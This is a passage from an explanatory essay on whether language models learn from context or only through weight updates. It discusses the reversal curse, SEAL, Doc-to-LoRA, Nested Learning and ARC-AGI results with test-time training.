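Byrnes also makes a broader argument about imitation. DeepMind's 2013 deep Q-network learned to play Atari games by trial and error, changing its weights as it went. Byrnes considers a transformer that is trained to predict the network's moves throughout a million steps of its learning and then frozen. He accepts that the transformer might play well, but denies that it would keep improving for another ten million moves and find strategies that the network had never used. To do that, it would have to reproduce in its activations, with its own weights fixed, the effect of millions of changes to the network's weights. In his view, the only practical way to find out where such a learning process leads is to run it.

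This doesn't conflict with the regression experiments. Byrnes cites *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* and grants that activations can imitate a small number of weight changes. The ridge learner needs only two running totals. One commenter on his argument trained a small network to imitate a simple rule for choosing between slot machines. The network was trained on runs of 50 steps and kept learning until step 100, but that rule also needs only a few totals. A deep Q-network, by contrast, stores what it has learned in all its weights. Another commenter cited a paper in which a transformer seemed to outperform the learner it had imitated. When Byrnes questioned him about the graph, the commenter agreed that he had misread it, because the transformer's training data had probably included the learner's later, better games.

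### Notes and stored activations

The most developed reply to Byrnes was that a model can write notes for itself. In the example of the weights, it could work out that a dax weighs 15 grams, write that down and start the next forward pass from there. A single pass through L layers allows at most L steps in a row, but a model that writes T tokens gets up to T × L, so the limit on one pass does not apply to the whole calculation. A model could also keep notes on its work, such as where to look first when a certain kind of bug comes back.

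Byrnes answered that notes only help a reader who can understand them. A student who received her own linear algebra notes before the course began would still have to take the course. "A dax weighs 15 grams" is a good note because the model already learned what a gram is in training. A note explaining what a matrix does would only add another paragraph to the explanations already in the textbook. At each pass, the model would have to interpret all the notes again, using weights that were never trained on the subject.

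When a language model reads a long text, it stores the activations it computes for each token and uses them to process later tokens. The commenter argued that, for predicting the next token, it makes little difference whether a concept is held in these activations or in changed weights. Once the model had written a good explanation of matrices, its early layers might form a useful representation of the idea at the end of that passage, which the model could then use whenever matrices came up.

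The activations stored at an early layer contain only the work of the layers below it, so the first layers of a new pass have access to little more than the words themselves. Only the later layers can use the richer results. The commenter accepted this but thought a model could get round it by putting what its later layers had worked out into words. Reinforcement learning might teach it to write explanations that suit its own early layers, to try several, and to notice when one had not worked. He conceded that current models are bad at this and that reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to teach it.

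The two ultimately disagree about whether a sentence can convey a new concept in a form that a model can use almost immediately. The number of layers doesn't settle this. Nobody has shown that linear algebra needs more steps than a large model has layers, and a concept might take many steps to discover but few to apply once someone has explained it well. But Byrnes is right that T × L is only an upper limit. Between passes, information reaches the early layers only through the choice of single tokens, so they lose much of what the model computed.

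The results from Kalamang and CL-bench partly fit his view. Models gained little from explanations, and they did especially badly on unfamiliar mathematical systems, where definitions build on one another. But the linguist who worked on Kanuri did no better than GPT-4.1, and models solved some of the mathematical tasks. If a model could never use a set of new definitions from its context, scores on those tasks should have been close to zero.

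Byrnes's argument is about models with fixed weights. He does not claim that language models are stupid or can never become superintelligent, and he doesn't deny that a model could learn linear algebra if engineers trained it on the textbook. On a task-transfer definition that lets the weights change, the model without linear algebra might pass. If only the context may change, Byrnes expects it to fail at something that students manage every year. Another reply was that this may seldom matter in practice, because pretraining already covers mathematics, statistics and computing, so a model might automate much research without needing a concept that nobody has written about. That could well be true of most jobs, but a definition that covers "any task a human can learn" includes the exceptions.

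### What a model trained on old books could test

Byrnes's prediction is easier to test than most claims about understanding, although he says nobody has run the experiment. Removing all linear algebra from modern text would take a lot of work, because it also appears in physics, economics and computer code. It would be simpler to train a model only on text from before a certain date and then teach it something developed after that date.

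The training data would have to predate the subject. Mathematicians were already writing about matrices in the 1850s, so a model trained on books from the 1920s would not work for Byrnes's example, though it could work for computer programming. The researchers would put a programming textbook in the model's context, check that it could answer the exercises, and then ask for programs unlike any in the book. They would also have to keep modern text out of the training data, such as the introduction to a later edition or a library's notes on a scan.

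If the model wrote those programs, Byrnes would be wrong, at least about programming. A failure would be harder to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1930 than is on the internet now, so the model might fail because it was weak in general. The researchers could check this by giving it a textbook on a subject that its old books did cover and asking questions of similar difficulty. They could also train a second model of the same size on the same amount of text, including text about programming. If the first model did well on the familiar subject and the second did well on the programming questions, the most likely cause of the first model's failure to program would be the missing concepts. The researchers could then fine-tune the first model on the programming textbook and repeat the questions, to test whether changing the weights helps as Byrnes expects.

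## The same facts taught by prompting and by fine-tuning

Byrnes's prediction is about a whole subject, but researchers have taught models small sets of invented facts both by prompting and by fine-tuning. In most of these experiments, the models could do more with facts in the prompt than with facts learned through ordinary fine-tuning.

### The reversal experiment

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, made up facts about fictional celebrities and fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. They divided the facts into three groups of 30 and wrote many paraphrases of each fact. In the first group, the name always came before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In the second, the description came first. The third group gave every fact in both orders, in separate documents, to show the model that such facts hold in both directions.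 They then asked the model new questions about the first two groups.

| Order in the training data | Correct answers, same order | Correct answers, reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% partly reflects the scoring, since a description is harder to match exactly than a name. In reverse order, the model failed completely. When asked who directed "A Journey Through Time", it gave Barrington's name no higher a probability than a random name from the data. Larger and smaller versions of GPT-3 failed in the same way, as did one of Meta's Llama models, and a larger set of 40,000 documents did not help.

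The same models could reverse a fact when it was in their context. Berglund and colleagues put the fact in the prompt as one sentence, along with three worked examples of reversal, and asked for it in the other order. Every version of GPT-3 got between 97% and 100% right, including one with only 350 million weights.

The likely cause is that these models learn to predict text from left to right. For a name n followed by a description d, training reduces the quantity

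−log P(n) − log P(d | n)

The second term gets smaller as the description becomes more probable after the name. The probability of the name after the description, P(n | d), does not appear, so training does not directly raise it. By Bayes' theorem,

P(n | d) = P(d | n) P(n) ÷ P(d)

A perfectly consistent reasoner who came to expect the description after the name would also come to expect the name after the description. But a network computes the probability for each order from different inputs, and the two need not agree. Berglund and colleagues sketch a similar explanation. When the sentence is in the context, attention heads can copy from it in either direction.

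People also find some things harder to recall backwards, such as the alphabet, but Berglund and colleagues knew of no human effect this stark. Someone who learned that Barrington directed the film could normally name its director the next day.

However, the failure comes from a particular way of training, not from storing facts in weights as such. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model with a different training objective, got about 80% right on a reversal task where Llama got 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on ordinary text and on the same text with its word order reversed, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. With the same amount of computing, these models did far better on reversal tasks than models trained in the usual way.

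### The whole dataset in the context

Berglund and colleagues' comparison gave prompting an advantage, because the prompted model had a single relevant sentence in its context while the fine-tuned one had to recall one fact among many. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) made the comparison fairer in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They put all or much of a training set into the context of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and fine-tuned the same model on the same material.

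On the fictional celebrities, the prompted model reversed the facts almost perfectly, while the fine-tuned model scored close to zero. This was worse than guessing, since the test offered four names for each description. Before training, Gemini had scored about as well as chance. Fine-tuning had taught it to produce certain names, and it chose one of those whatever the question was.

Lampinen and colleagues also built new datasets out of nonsense words, so that pretraining could not have covered the facts.

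- A hundred comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". The test was whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp.
- Sixty-nine syllogisms, such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." The model had to conclude that all troff are yomp.
- 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects. The facts followed real ones, but dogs became "gruds", mammals "abmes" and warm-blooded "rony". If one article stated that gruds are abmes and another that abmes are rony, the model had to work out that gruds are rony.

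Gemini did better on all three with the material in its context. The advantage was large on the syllogisms, smaller on the comparisons, and moderate overall on the articles. Within the articles, it almost disappeared for categories about which the training data gave only one fact. The fine-tuned model could reverse some of the facts in the articles, perhaps because they supported one another. A model that has learned both "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" can use either fact to infer that an eagle is a bird.

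The results also suggest that prompting has weaknesses. Long contexts caused interference, so Lampinen and colleagues put only about an eighth of the articles in the prompt. When they gave the celebrities nonsense names, the prompted model's score fell considerably. A smaller version of Gemini did worse on the syllogisms with a prompt than after fine-tuning. All these results come from one family of models, which Google has since replaced.

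Lampinen and colleagues also ran a preliminary test with a made-up mathematical procedure instead of facts. The procedure resembles taking a derivative but follows different rules. For instance, a term c·xᵉ becomes (c + e)·xᵉ⁺², so 3x² becomes 5x⁴. Prompting worked better than fine-tuning when there were few examples. Adding more made little difference to the prompted model, but the fine-tuned model kept improving. So which method appears to work better may depend on how many examples a test provides.

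### Training on the model's own inferences

If a model can draw a conclusion from facts in its context, engineers can save the conclusion and train the model on it. Lampinen and colleagues generated such conclusions in two ways. They asked a model to rephrase and reverse single sentences, so that "trillips are taller than zax" also gave "zax are shorter than trillips". They also put the whole dataset in the context and asked for everything that followed from one document combined with the others. They then fine-tuned Gemini on both the original data and these inferences.

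The extra data nearly removed the reversal failure on the celebrities. On the articles, fine-tuning with the inferences often worked better than prompting. The inferences added no outside facts, since they all followed from the original data. But a fine-tuned model may be unable to use a consequence that its training text only implies, so writing the consequence out gives it another sentence to learn. Students do something similar when they read a chapter and then write down what follows from it.

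This result makes it hard to argue that the real learning happens only in the context or only in the weights. In this procedure, the model works out the consequences in its context, and fine-tuning stores them in its weights. But Lampinen and colleagues had to design the prompts and run the training, so the model did only part of the work.

### SEAL: a model that writes its own lessons

A system called SEAL gives the model more of that work. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write text, called a self-edit, that a program then uses to fine-tune the model. Their main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, and passages from SQuAD, a collection of short texts with questions about them.

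1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of things that follow from it.
2. A program fine-tunes a copy of the model on the passage and the list.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The program repeats this for five lists per passage, with 50 passages, and picks the list that led to the best answers for each.
5. It fine-tunes the original model to write lists like the 50 winners.

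After two rounds, Zweiger and colleagues tested the model on new passages. In one test they updated the model separately for each passage, and in the other they trained it on 200 passages at once.

| Training material | Correct answers, one passage | Correct answers, 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the untrained model's list | 39.7% | 41.0% |
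| Passage and a list by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and SEAL's list | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone barely improved the model's answers to the questions, although the model could understand the same passage when it was in the context. Its answers improved more when the training included the lists, and practice at writing the lists made them more useful.

The instruction a person chose mattered about as much as that practice. When Zweiger and colleagues asked the untrained model to rewrite the passage in several ways instead of listing implications, it reached 49.4%, more than SEAL reached with lists after two rounds of practice. Practice then raised the rewriting score to 55.6%. Two rounds of practice added between 2.5 and 11.4 percentage points across five instructions.

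SEAL is also slow. Testing one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds because it requires fine-tuning and evaluating a whole model, and each round of practice took about six hours on two high-end chips. When the model learned a series of passages one after another, its answers about the earlier ones gradually got worse. Practice also requires questions with known answers for every passage. A colleague might ask a trainee a few questions about the invoices, but most of what people read at work doesn't come with such questions.

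In both SEAL and *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), the model chooses only the training data and settings for a self-edit. Engineers choose the procedure that turns these into new weights. The 2026 study points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system.

### Doc-to-LoRA: weights from a single reading

Doc-to-LoRA, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, replaces the many small steps of a fine-tuning run with one calculation by a second network. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, based it on a slower method called context distillation, which trains a model without a document to answer as it would if it had the document. Context distillation looks for new weights θ′ that minimise

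KL( p_θ(y | x, c) ‖ p_θ′(y | x) )

Here c is the document, x a question and y an answer. The first probability comes from the original model with the document in its context, and the second from the changed model without it. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the second set of probabilities is from the first and is zero when they match. If the minimisation succeeds for a wide range of questions, the changed model behaves as though the document were still in its context.

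The change itself takes a compact form called LoRA, or low-rank adaptation:

W′ = W + αBA

W is one of the model's tables of weights, A and B are two much thinner tables, and α sets the size of the change. If W had 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, it would contain 4 million weights. At rank 8, which Charakorn and colleagues used for each stretch of text, A and B would together contain only 32,000 numbers.

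Doc-to-LoRA produces these numbers as follows.

1. The model reads the document once, while software records its activations at each layer.
2. The second network, called a hypernetwork, converts the activations into a pair of tables, A and B, for each layer.
3. The software adds the resulting changes to the model's weights.
4. The model answers questions without the document.

No training takes place on the new document. The hypernetwork was trained beforehand on about 3.2 million texts with questions, and learned from them what changes context distillation would tend to make. As with pretraining, a definition would have to specify whether those texts count as experience.

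Charakorn and colleagues tested the method mainly on a Google model with about 2 billion weights. On SQuAD passages, the changed model achieved 82.5% of the original model's score with the passage in its context. The update took less than a second, compared with more than 100 seconds for ordinary context distillation. Results on longer documents varied more. The table gives each score as a percentage of the original model's score with the document (cut short where necessary) in its context.

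| Set of questions | Doc-to-LoRA | Distillation with 25 practice questions | Distillation on the test question itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 86% | 75% | 90% |
| MultiFieldQA | 48% | 53% | 104% |
| QASPER | 53% | 48% | 95% |
| Typical time for an update | 0.2 seconds | 7 to 8 minutes | 40 seconds |

The last column shows what a weight change made for one known question can achieve, so it is an upper limit and not a practical method. Doc-to-LoRA came close to this limit on one set but reached only about half of it on the other two. The small model was also weak on all three sets, scoring between 0.34 and 0.39 out of 1 with the document in its context.

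An update could also harm answers on other subjects. Charakorn and colleagues fed the hypernetwork the sentence "You are a useful assistant" and then asked unrelated questions from SQuAD. The changed model scored 0.096, against 0.201 for the original model with the same sentence in its context. Ordinary distillation did not cause this drop. They suspect that the hypernetwork learned to assume every question would be about the document, because all its training questions were.

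Doc-to-LoRA is hard to classify under definitions that exclude "task-specific retraining", as IEEE's does, because the weights change for a specific document but no one retrains the model. Whether the weights changed is also a poor guide to how long a lesson will last. The software can remove Doc-to-LoRA's change and restore the original weights, while a prompted lesson can last for years if a harness keeps supplying it.

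### Memories that update at different speeds

*Nested Learning* treats the context and the weights as two memories that differ in how often they change. It orders the parts of a model by update frequency, the number of updates per training step on one piece of data. In an ordinary transformer, attention adapts to every new context, and the paper assigns it an infinite frequency. The layers that hold most long-term knowledge have a frequency of zero once pretraining ends. The paper compares the result to anterograde amnesia, in which people keep their old memories but cannot form new lasting ones.

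The similarity is easiest to see in linear attention, a simplified form of attention that keeps a running table M. Its update rule stands first below, and a training step for a single layer of weights W second:

M_new = M + v kᵀ

W_new = W − η u xᵀ

In the first rule, k is a key that describes what the model has just read, and v is the value to store with it. In the second, x is the input, u measures the error in the output, and η sets the step size. Each rule adds the product of two lists of numbers to a table.

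Suppose a model has to learn two of the firm's rules for invoices. Tyres are the input (1, 0) and van repairs are (0, 1), while the codes are 1 for stock and −1 for transport. The tables M and W both start as (0, 0). When the prompt states that tyres are stock, linear attention adds 1 × (1, 0) to M. When it states that repairs are transport, linear attention adds −1 × (0, 1), which makes M (1, −1). In training, the model first outputs 0 for tyres when the answer should be 1, an error of −1. With η = 1, the training step subtracts −1 × (1, 0) from W, which makes it (1, 0). The error for repairs is +1, so the next step makes W (1, −1). Both tables now contain the same two rules, but the software clears M when the text ends and keeps W.

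*Nested Learning* proposes memories that update at several speeds between these extremes. The faster ones would adapt and forget quickly, and the slower ones would keep what proved useful for longer. On this view, the test-time training used on ARC puzzles is also in-context learning, because what the model learned disappears with the context that produced it.

The argument shows convincingly that changes to activations can count as learning, just as changes to weights can. The paper defines learning as the process of acquiring effective and useful memory, without reference to either. But update speed does not explain every difference between the two. Berglund and colleagues' models could reverse a fact when it was in the prompt, but not when they had learned the same fact through fine-tuning. Added inferences or a different training objective can largely remove that gap, so it seems to depend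 more on how the fact got into the weights than on how rarely the weights change.

### What the choice changes in practice

Even if prompting and fine-tuning differ only in degree, the difference matters to a firm deciding how to teach a model its rules. A prompt takes little effort to write, but a long one takes a lot of memory to use. Charakorn and colleagues' model needed more than 12 gigabytes of additional memory to answer from a 128,000-token text in its context, but less than 50 megabytes when the text was in its weights. A clerk with one question about a manual would do better to paste it into the prompt, while a firm whose staff consult it all day might prefer to pay for an update to the weights.

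The context also has a fixed size. The same model could handle about 8,000 tokens, and beyond that it became much worse at finding a four-digit number hidden in filler text. With Doc-to-LoRA, its accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to 40,000 tokens, although recalling one number is much easier than understanding a book. SEAL scored only 3.2 points lower with 200 passages than with one, which also suggests that weights can store a good deal of text at once.

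Mistakes are easier to undo in a model's context than in its weights. If the clerk types a rule incorrectly, she can delete it without affecting the model's other skills. A weight update can damage those skills, and removing one fact from a fine-tuned model is harder than deleting a line. Engineers can avoid part of this problem by keeping the update separate, as Doc-to-LoRA does, so that they can remove all of it. But they then have to decide when to use it, and it is harder to say whether a model can keep adding such updates over months of work.

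People choose most of the material in all these methods. SEAL's model writes part of its own training text, but Zweiger and colleagues supplied the passages, the questions and the instruction to list implications. A human trainee also relies on others for material, but she decides for herself which confusing invoices to look at again. Neither SEAL nor Doc-to-LoRA lets the model make that kind of choice.

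## ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2: training on puzzles before and during the test

A model can learn facts from a passage, but a new job usually also involves rules that nobody has written down. The ARC-AGI puzzles test whether a person or machine can work out such a rule from about three examples. They come from François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which is also the basis for ARC Prize's efficiency requirement.

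Chollet argued that researchers learn little about intelligence from programs that beat champions at chess or video games. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning and could have learned many other things. A machine's skill doesn't support that conclusion, because its developers can give it as much skill as they like without making it any better at learning.

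Developers can make a program skilled at a task by building in knowledge, as IBM did with Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, or by supplying more training data. Chollet describes a hypothetical program that stores a huge number of situations from a video game, each with a good response, and treats every new situation like the most similar stored one. With enough data from any one game, it could play that game well but would be useless at anything else. OpenAI Five trained on 45,000 years of play at the video game Dota 2 and beat top players, but within days of its public release, weaker players had found ways to beat it reliably.

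### A formula for learning efficiency

Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how much skill a system gains on new tasks for the prior knowledge and experience it uses. In simplified form, a system's intelligence is the average, over a chosen range of tasks, of

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Let S be the shortest program that does a task well enough. H(S) is the amount of information in S, and H(S | X) is the amount still missing for someone who already has X.

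- Priors are the share of S that the system contains before it starts on the task, or (H(S) − H(S | system)) ÷ H(S).
- Experience is the relevant information that the system receives in training and has not yet absorbed, added up over every step and divided by H(S).
- Generalisation difficulty is the share of S that is still missing when someone has both the initial system and the simplest program that fits the training examples. If these already provide everything the test requires, the difficulty is zero.

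Suppose that S, for sorting the firm's invoices, contains 1,000 bits of information, and that three systems all end up sorting equally well.

| System | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Slow learner | 0.1 | 9.0 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| System with the whole program built in | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

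Both learners start with 100 of the bits. The quick learner learns the other 900 the first time it sees them. The slow learner has to see them ten times, and each time counts as experience. The third system needs no experience, but it has nothing left to generalise to, so its score is zero no matter how well it sorts.

Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real system, because no general method finds the shortest program for a task. Chollet offered the formula as a guide for research and accepted that other definitions may be valid. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, accepts efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people ordinarily mean by the word. The formula also depends on the range of tasks, and Chollet chose tasks that matter to people. He concedes that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense,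 which Goldfeder and colleagues call a contradiction in terms.

### A puzzle with a red shape and a blue shape

With the puzzles, Chollet tried to hold priors and experience steady instead of measuring them. People wrote the puzzles by hand and gave each its own rule. In one, every example consists of two coloured grids. The first grid contains a red shape and a blue shape some distance apart, and in the second the red shape has moved towards the blue one until they touch. A single row might change like this:

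red, empty, empty, empty, blue → empty, empty, empty, red, blue

The solver then receives a new first grid and has to produce the second. Nobody states the rule, so the solver must work out which shape moves, in which direction and where it stops. Grids can have up to 30 rows, 30 columns and ten colours. A single wrong square makes an answer wrong, and solvers now get two attempts.

The puzzles are meant to require only what psychologists call core knowledge, which Chollet took to be innate. It includes small numbers, simple geometry, and the ideas that objects hold together and agents pursue goals. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that two people who tried the original private puzzles solved 97% and 98% of them. ARC-AGI-2 appeared in 2025 with the same format and more complex rules. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that each ARC-AGI-2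 puzzle was solved by at least two members of the public without prior training.

### Updating the weights for each puzzle

In the first ARC competition, in 2020, the best program solved about 20% of the private puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of handwritten operations. GPT-3 solved none of the public puzzles from a prompt. Scores rose sharply in 2024, when many competitors adopted test-time training, which briefly fine-tunes a model on the examples in the puzzle it has to solve.

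*The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) describes one version in detail. The researchers started with Meta's Llama models, which they had already fine-tuned on artificial puzzles.

1. The software takes the example pairs of a new puzzle and holds one back. The other pairs become the examples of a smaller puzzle whose answer is known. A puzzle with three pairs yields three of these.
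2. It makes more practice puzzles by flipping and rotating the grids, swapping colours and reordering the examples, up to 250 for each puzzle.
3. It trains a small LoRA update on this practice material in a few steps, leaving the original weights unchanged.
4. The updated model solves several altered versions of the real test grid. The software reverses the alterations, counts the votes and submits the two most common answers.
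5. For the next puzzle, the software discards the update and starts again from the original weights.

Akyürek and colleagues also tried the method, without the flips and colour swaps, on BIG-Bench Hard, which has 27 kinds of reasoning task written mostly in ordinary language. They gave the model ten examples of each and did not train it on artificial tasks beforehand.

| Model and test | Without the update | With the update |
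|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights, 80 public ARC puzzles | 5% | 29% |
| 8 billion weights, 400 public ARC puzzles | 18.3% | 47.1% |
| 8 billion weights, BIG-Bench Hard | 50.5% | 57.8% |

The average person scored 60.2% on the public ARC puzzles. Akyürek and colleagues introduced the voting procedure at the same time as the update, so the update accounts for only part of the increase to 47.1%. Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman, who pioneered test-time training on ARC, measured the two effects separately in *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025). On private puzzles, voting over altered versions multiplied their model's accuracy by 2.6, and test-time training then tripled it. The update therefore seems to matter a great deal, at least on ARC. It helped less on BIG-Bench Hard, where it lowered the score on one kind of task, evaluating logical expressions, from 85.7% to 80.4%.

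The software adapts from puzzle to puzzle without human help. But engineers who knew ARC had designed it to use flipped and recoloured versions of the puzzles, knowing that these would still be valid. Without these versions, the smallest model solved 55% fewer puzzles. A person would have to notice such symmetries without being told, although core knowledge might make them obvious.

The model solved 24% fewer puzzles when Akyürek and colleagues trained a single update for all 80 instead of training a separate one for each puzzle and then discarding it, perhaps because what it learned from different puzzles interfered. Because the system discards each update, it finishes the test no better at ARC than when it started. This doesn't meet Peter Voss's condition that learning be cumulative, but Chollet's formula permits it because he assumed for simplicity that a learner starts every task afresh.

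Teams using test-time training won the next two competitions. In 2024 the ARChitects solved 53.5% of the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. In 2025 NVARC, a team from Nvidia, solved 24.03% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at about $0.20 per puzzle. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that entries in 2025 ran on four graphics chips without internet access and had 12 hours for 240 puzzles, or three minutes each on average.

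### Practice before the test

These systems had also practised on similar puzzles before the competition. In 2019 Chollet had wanted a test that worked like "a game for which it is not possible to practice in advance". By 2024, competitors could download 400,000 artificial ARC-style puzzles and a program that generates endless variations on the 400 public training puzzles. MindsAI, the team with the highest score that year, had trained its model on the public evaluation puzzles and on artificial ones. It solved 55.5% of the private puzzles but could not win a prize because it kept its method secret.

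NVARC did the same on a large scale. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes NVARC's entry as a 4-billion-weight model that relied on artificial data and test-time training. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on these puzzles, reports that the team's software produced 103,000 valid puzzles by mixing concepts, and elsewhere gives a total of 266,000.

This looks like the second of Chollet's two ways to obtain skill. But with only its practice on artificial puzzles, before the update, Akyürek and colleagues' larger model solved just 18.3%. The practice seems mainly to have prepared it to benefit from training on the examples, much as reinforcement learning on eleven languages prepared a small model to use a Kalamang dictionary.

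CompressARC, a program by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, solves some puzzles without any pretraining. It starts with a network of only 76,000 weights, set to random values, and trains it on a single puzzle with no other data. This takes about 20 minutes on one graphics chip, and the process starts again for the next puzzle. CompressARC solves 20% of the evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 4% of those in ARC-AGI-2. Its only prior knowledge is built into the design of the network. The 2020 winner reached a similar score on ARC-AGI-1 with handwritten operations.

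### o3: a broadly trained model used unchanged

In December 2024, OpenAI let ARC Prize test a preview of o3, a language model trained to write out its reasoning at length before answering. It had broad training but, unlike the competition winners, was not fine-tuned on each puzzle's examples. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports its results on 100 non-public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

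| Setting | Samples per puzzle | Score | Estimated cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower computing | 6 | 75.7% | $26 |
| Higher computing | 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |

In the more expensive setting, o3 produced an average of 57 million tokens per puzzle. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle. The costs for o3 are uncertain because OpenAI later released a different version of the model, so ARC Prize now estimates them from the price of o3-pro. When the results first came out, Willison's *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* reported a cost of $6,677 for the 400 public puzzles in the cheaper setting, or about $17 each.

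ARC Prize did not know how the preview worked. Its best guess was that the model searched through many possible lines of reasoning, each of which acted as a program in ordinary language for solving the puzzle. If so, the model adapted to each puzzle by writing text in its own context. A competition entry adapted by changing its weights, but in both cases the adaptation lasted only until the next puzzle.

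OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the public training set, which would be 300 puzzles. ARC Prize had no version without this training to compare it with. OpenAI said it had not trained the o3 it released in April 2025 directly on ARC. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), this version solved 53% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles at its medium setting, far fewer than the preview. The drop does not show how much the 300 puzzles had helped, because the released o3 was a different model with less computing available, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat. On ARC-AGI-2 it solved under 3%.

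Later models have done much better. In July 2026, ARC Prize's page on Claude Opus 5 listed a verified score of 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1. On ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues' report on 2025 includes a verified score of 31% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at $0.81 per puzzle. A harness from the company Poetiq raised this to 54%, at $31 per puzzle, by having the same model check and revise its answers. Both ARC-AGI-2 scores date from late 2025, so they probably understate what current models can do.

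### Familiar colours and private puzzles

ARC Prize gives language models each grid as rows of digits. Its website shows 3 as green and 6 as magenta, but the digits themselves don't suggest those colours. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, its instructions mentioned neither ARC nor colours, yet the model used the labels "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. Chollet and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material. They can't tell whether Google included it on purpose, or how much it helped.

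The colours show that the model was familiar with the puzzle format, but it could have learned the colours from the public puzzles or discussions of them without having seen any of the test puzzles.

Keeping the test puzzles private prevents a model from memorising the answers, but the model can still train on similar puzzles. Chollet and colleagues think the public and private puzzles may now be so alike that such training inflates scores. Solving a private puzzle of a familiar kind does not show that a model could handle a new kind of rule.

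ARC Prize does not test most commercial models on its best-protected puzzles, because these models run on their developers' computers and testing them means sending the puzzles there. It uses a separate "semi-private" set for these models, and o3's scores come from that set. Only entries that run offline, such as NVARC's, are tested on the fully private set.

In 2024 ARC Prize checked for overfitting by comparing scores on the semi-private and public sets, and treated a gap of more than 10 percentage points as a warning. In its cheaper setting, the o3 preview scored 75.7% on the semi-private set and 82.8% on the public set, a gap of 7.1 points. A system that combined Akyürek and colleagues' method with a program-writing model scored 47.5% and 62.8%, a gap of 15.3 points. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that the semi-private puzzles may differ more from their system's training material than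 the public ones do. The comparison would miss practice that helps equally on both sets.

Some critics doubt that even a clean ARC score would mean much. In Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, the computer scientist Ben Recht objects that ARC is "so specific and weird" that nothing about it is general. He has a point, because a system that does well on ARC may, like AlphaZero's algorithm, be able to learn only one family of tasks. It might still struggle to learn bookkeeping from a colleague.

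### Three ways to charge for pretraining

To compare learning efficiency, testers have to decide whether pretraining counts against a model. They could treat it as experience, treat it as the machine's version of evolution, or ignore it.

A small model with test-time training, like the 2024 winner, and the released version of o3 each solve about half of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. We can suppose a ten-year-old child does equally well. All three get about three examples per puzzle, so their ranking depends on what else testers count.

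| What testers count | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All earlier experience, including pretraining and childhood | Child | Small model | o3 |
| Only what came after pretraining or birth | o3 | Small model | Child |
| Only the cost of taking the test | Small model | o3 | Child |

If all earlier experience counts, the child easily ranks first, because she has encountered far fewer words than either model. The order of the two models is a guess, since OpenAI has not disclosed how much data it used for o3.

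If pretraining counts as evolution, a model's experience begins when pretraining ends, and the child's begins at birth. The released o3 was not trained directly on ARC, so it comes first, provided its later training included little similar material. The small model may have practised on 400,000 artificial puzzles, which would take a person about 6,700 hours at one minute each. The child has been awake for about 50,000 hours, so she comes last. She could overtake the small model if testers counted only relevant experience, such as her time spent on jigsaws, building blocks and drawing.

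If testers ignore training before the test, they can rank learners by their cost per puzzle during it. The 2024 competition allowed about $10 of computing for 100 puzzles, or $0.10 each. On ARC-AGI-2, o3 at its medium setting cost $2.52 per puzzle, and ARC Prize paid people about $5. ARC Prize's reporting is closest to this method because it gives costs with scores and leaves out the cost of pretraining.

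Chollet's formula counts both priors and experience against a system, so it does not support ignoring pretraining. Priors can never exceed 1, because a system cannot start with more than the whole solution, but experience can go far above 1 if a system learns slowly and needs the same information many times. Treating pretraining as a prior would therefore limit how much it counts against the system, but it would also reduce the generalisation difficulty, because the pretrained model starts closer to the solution.

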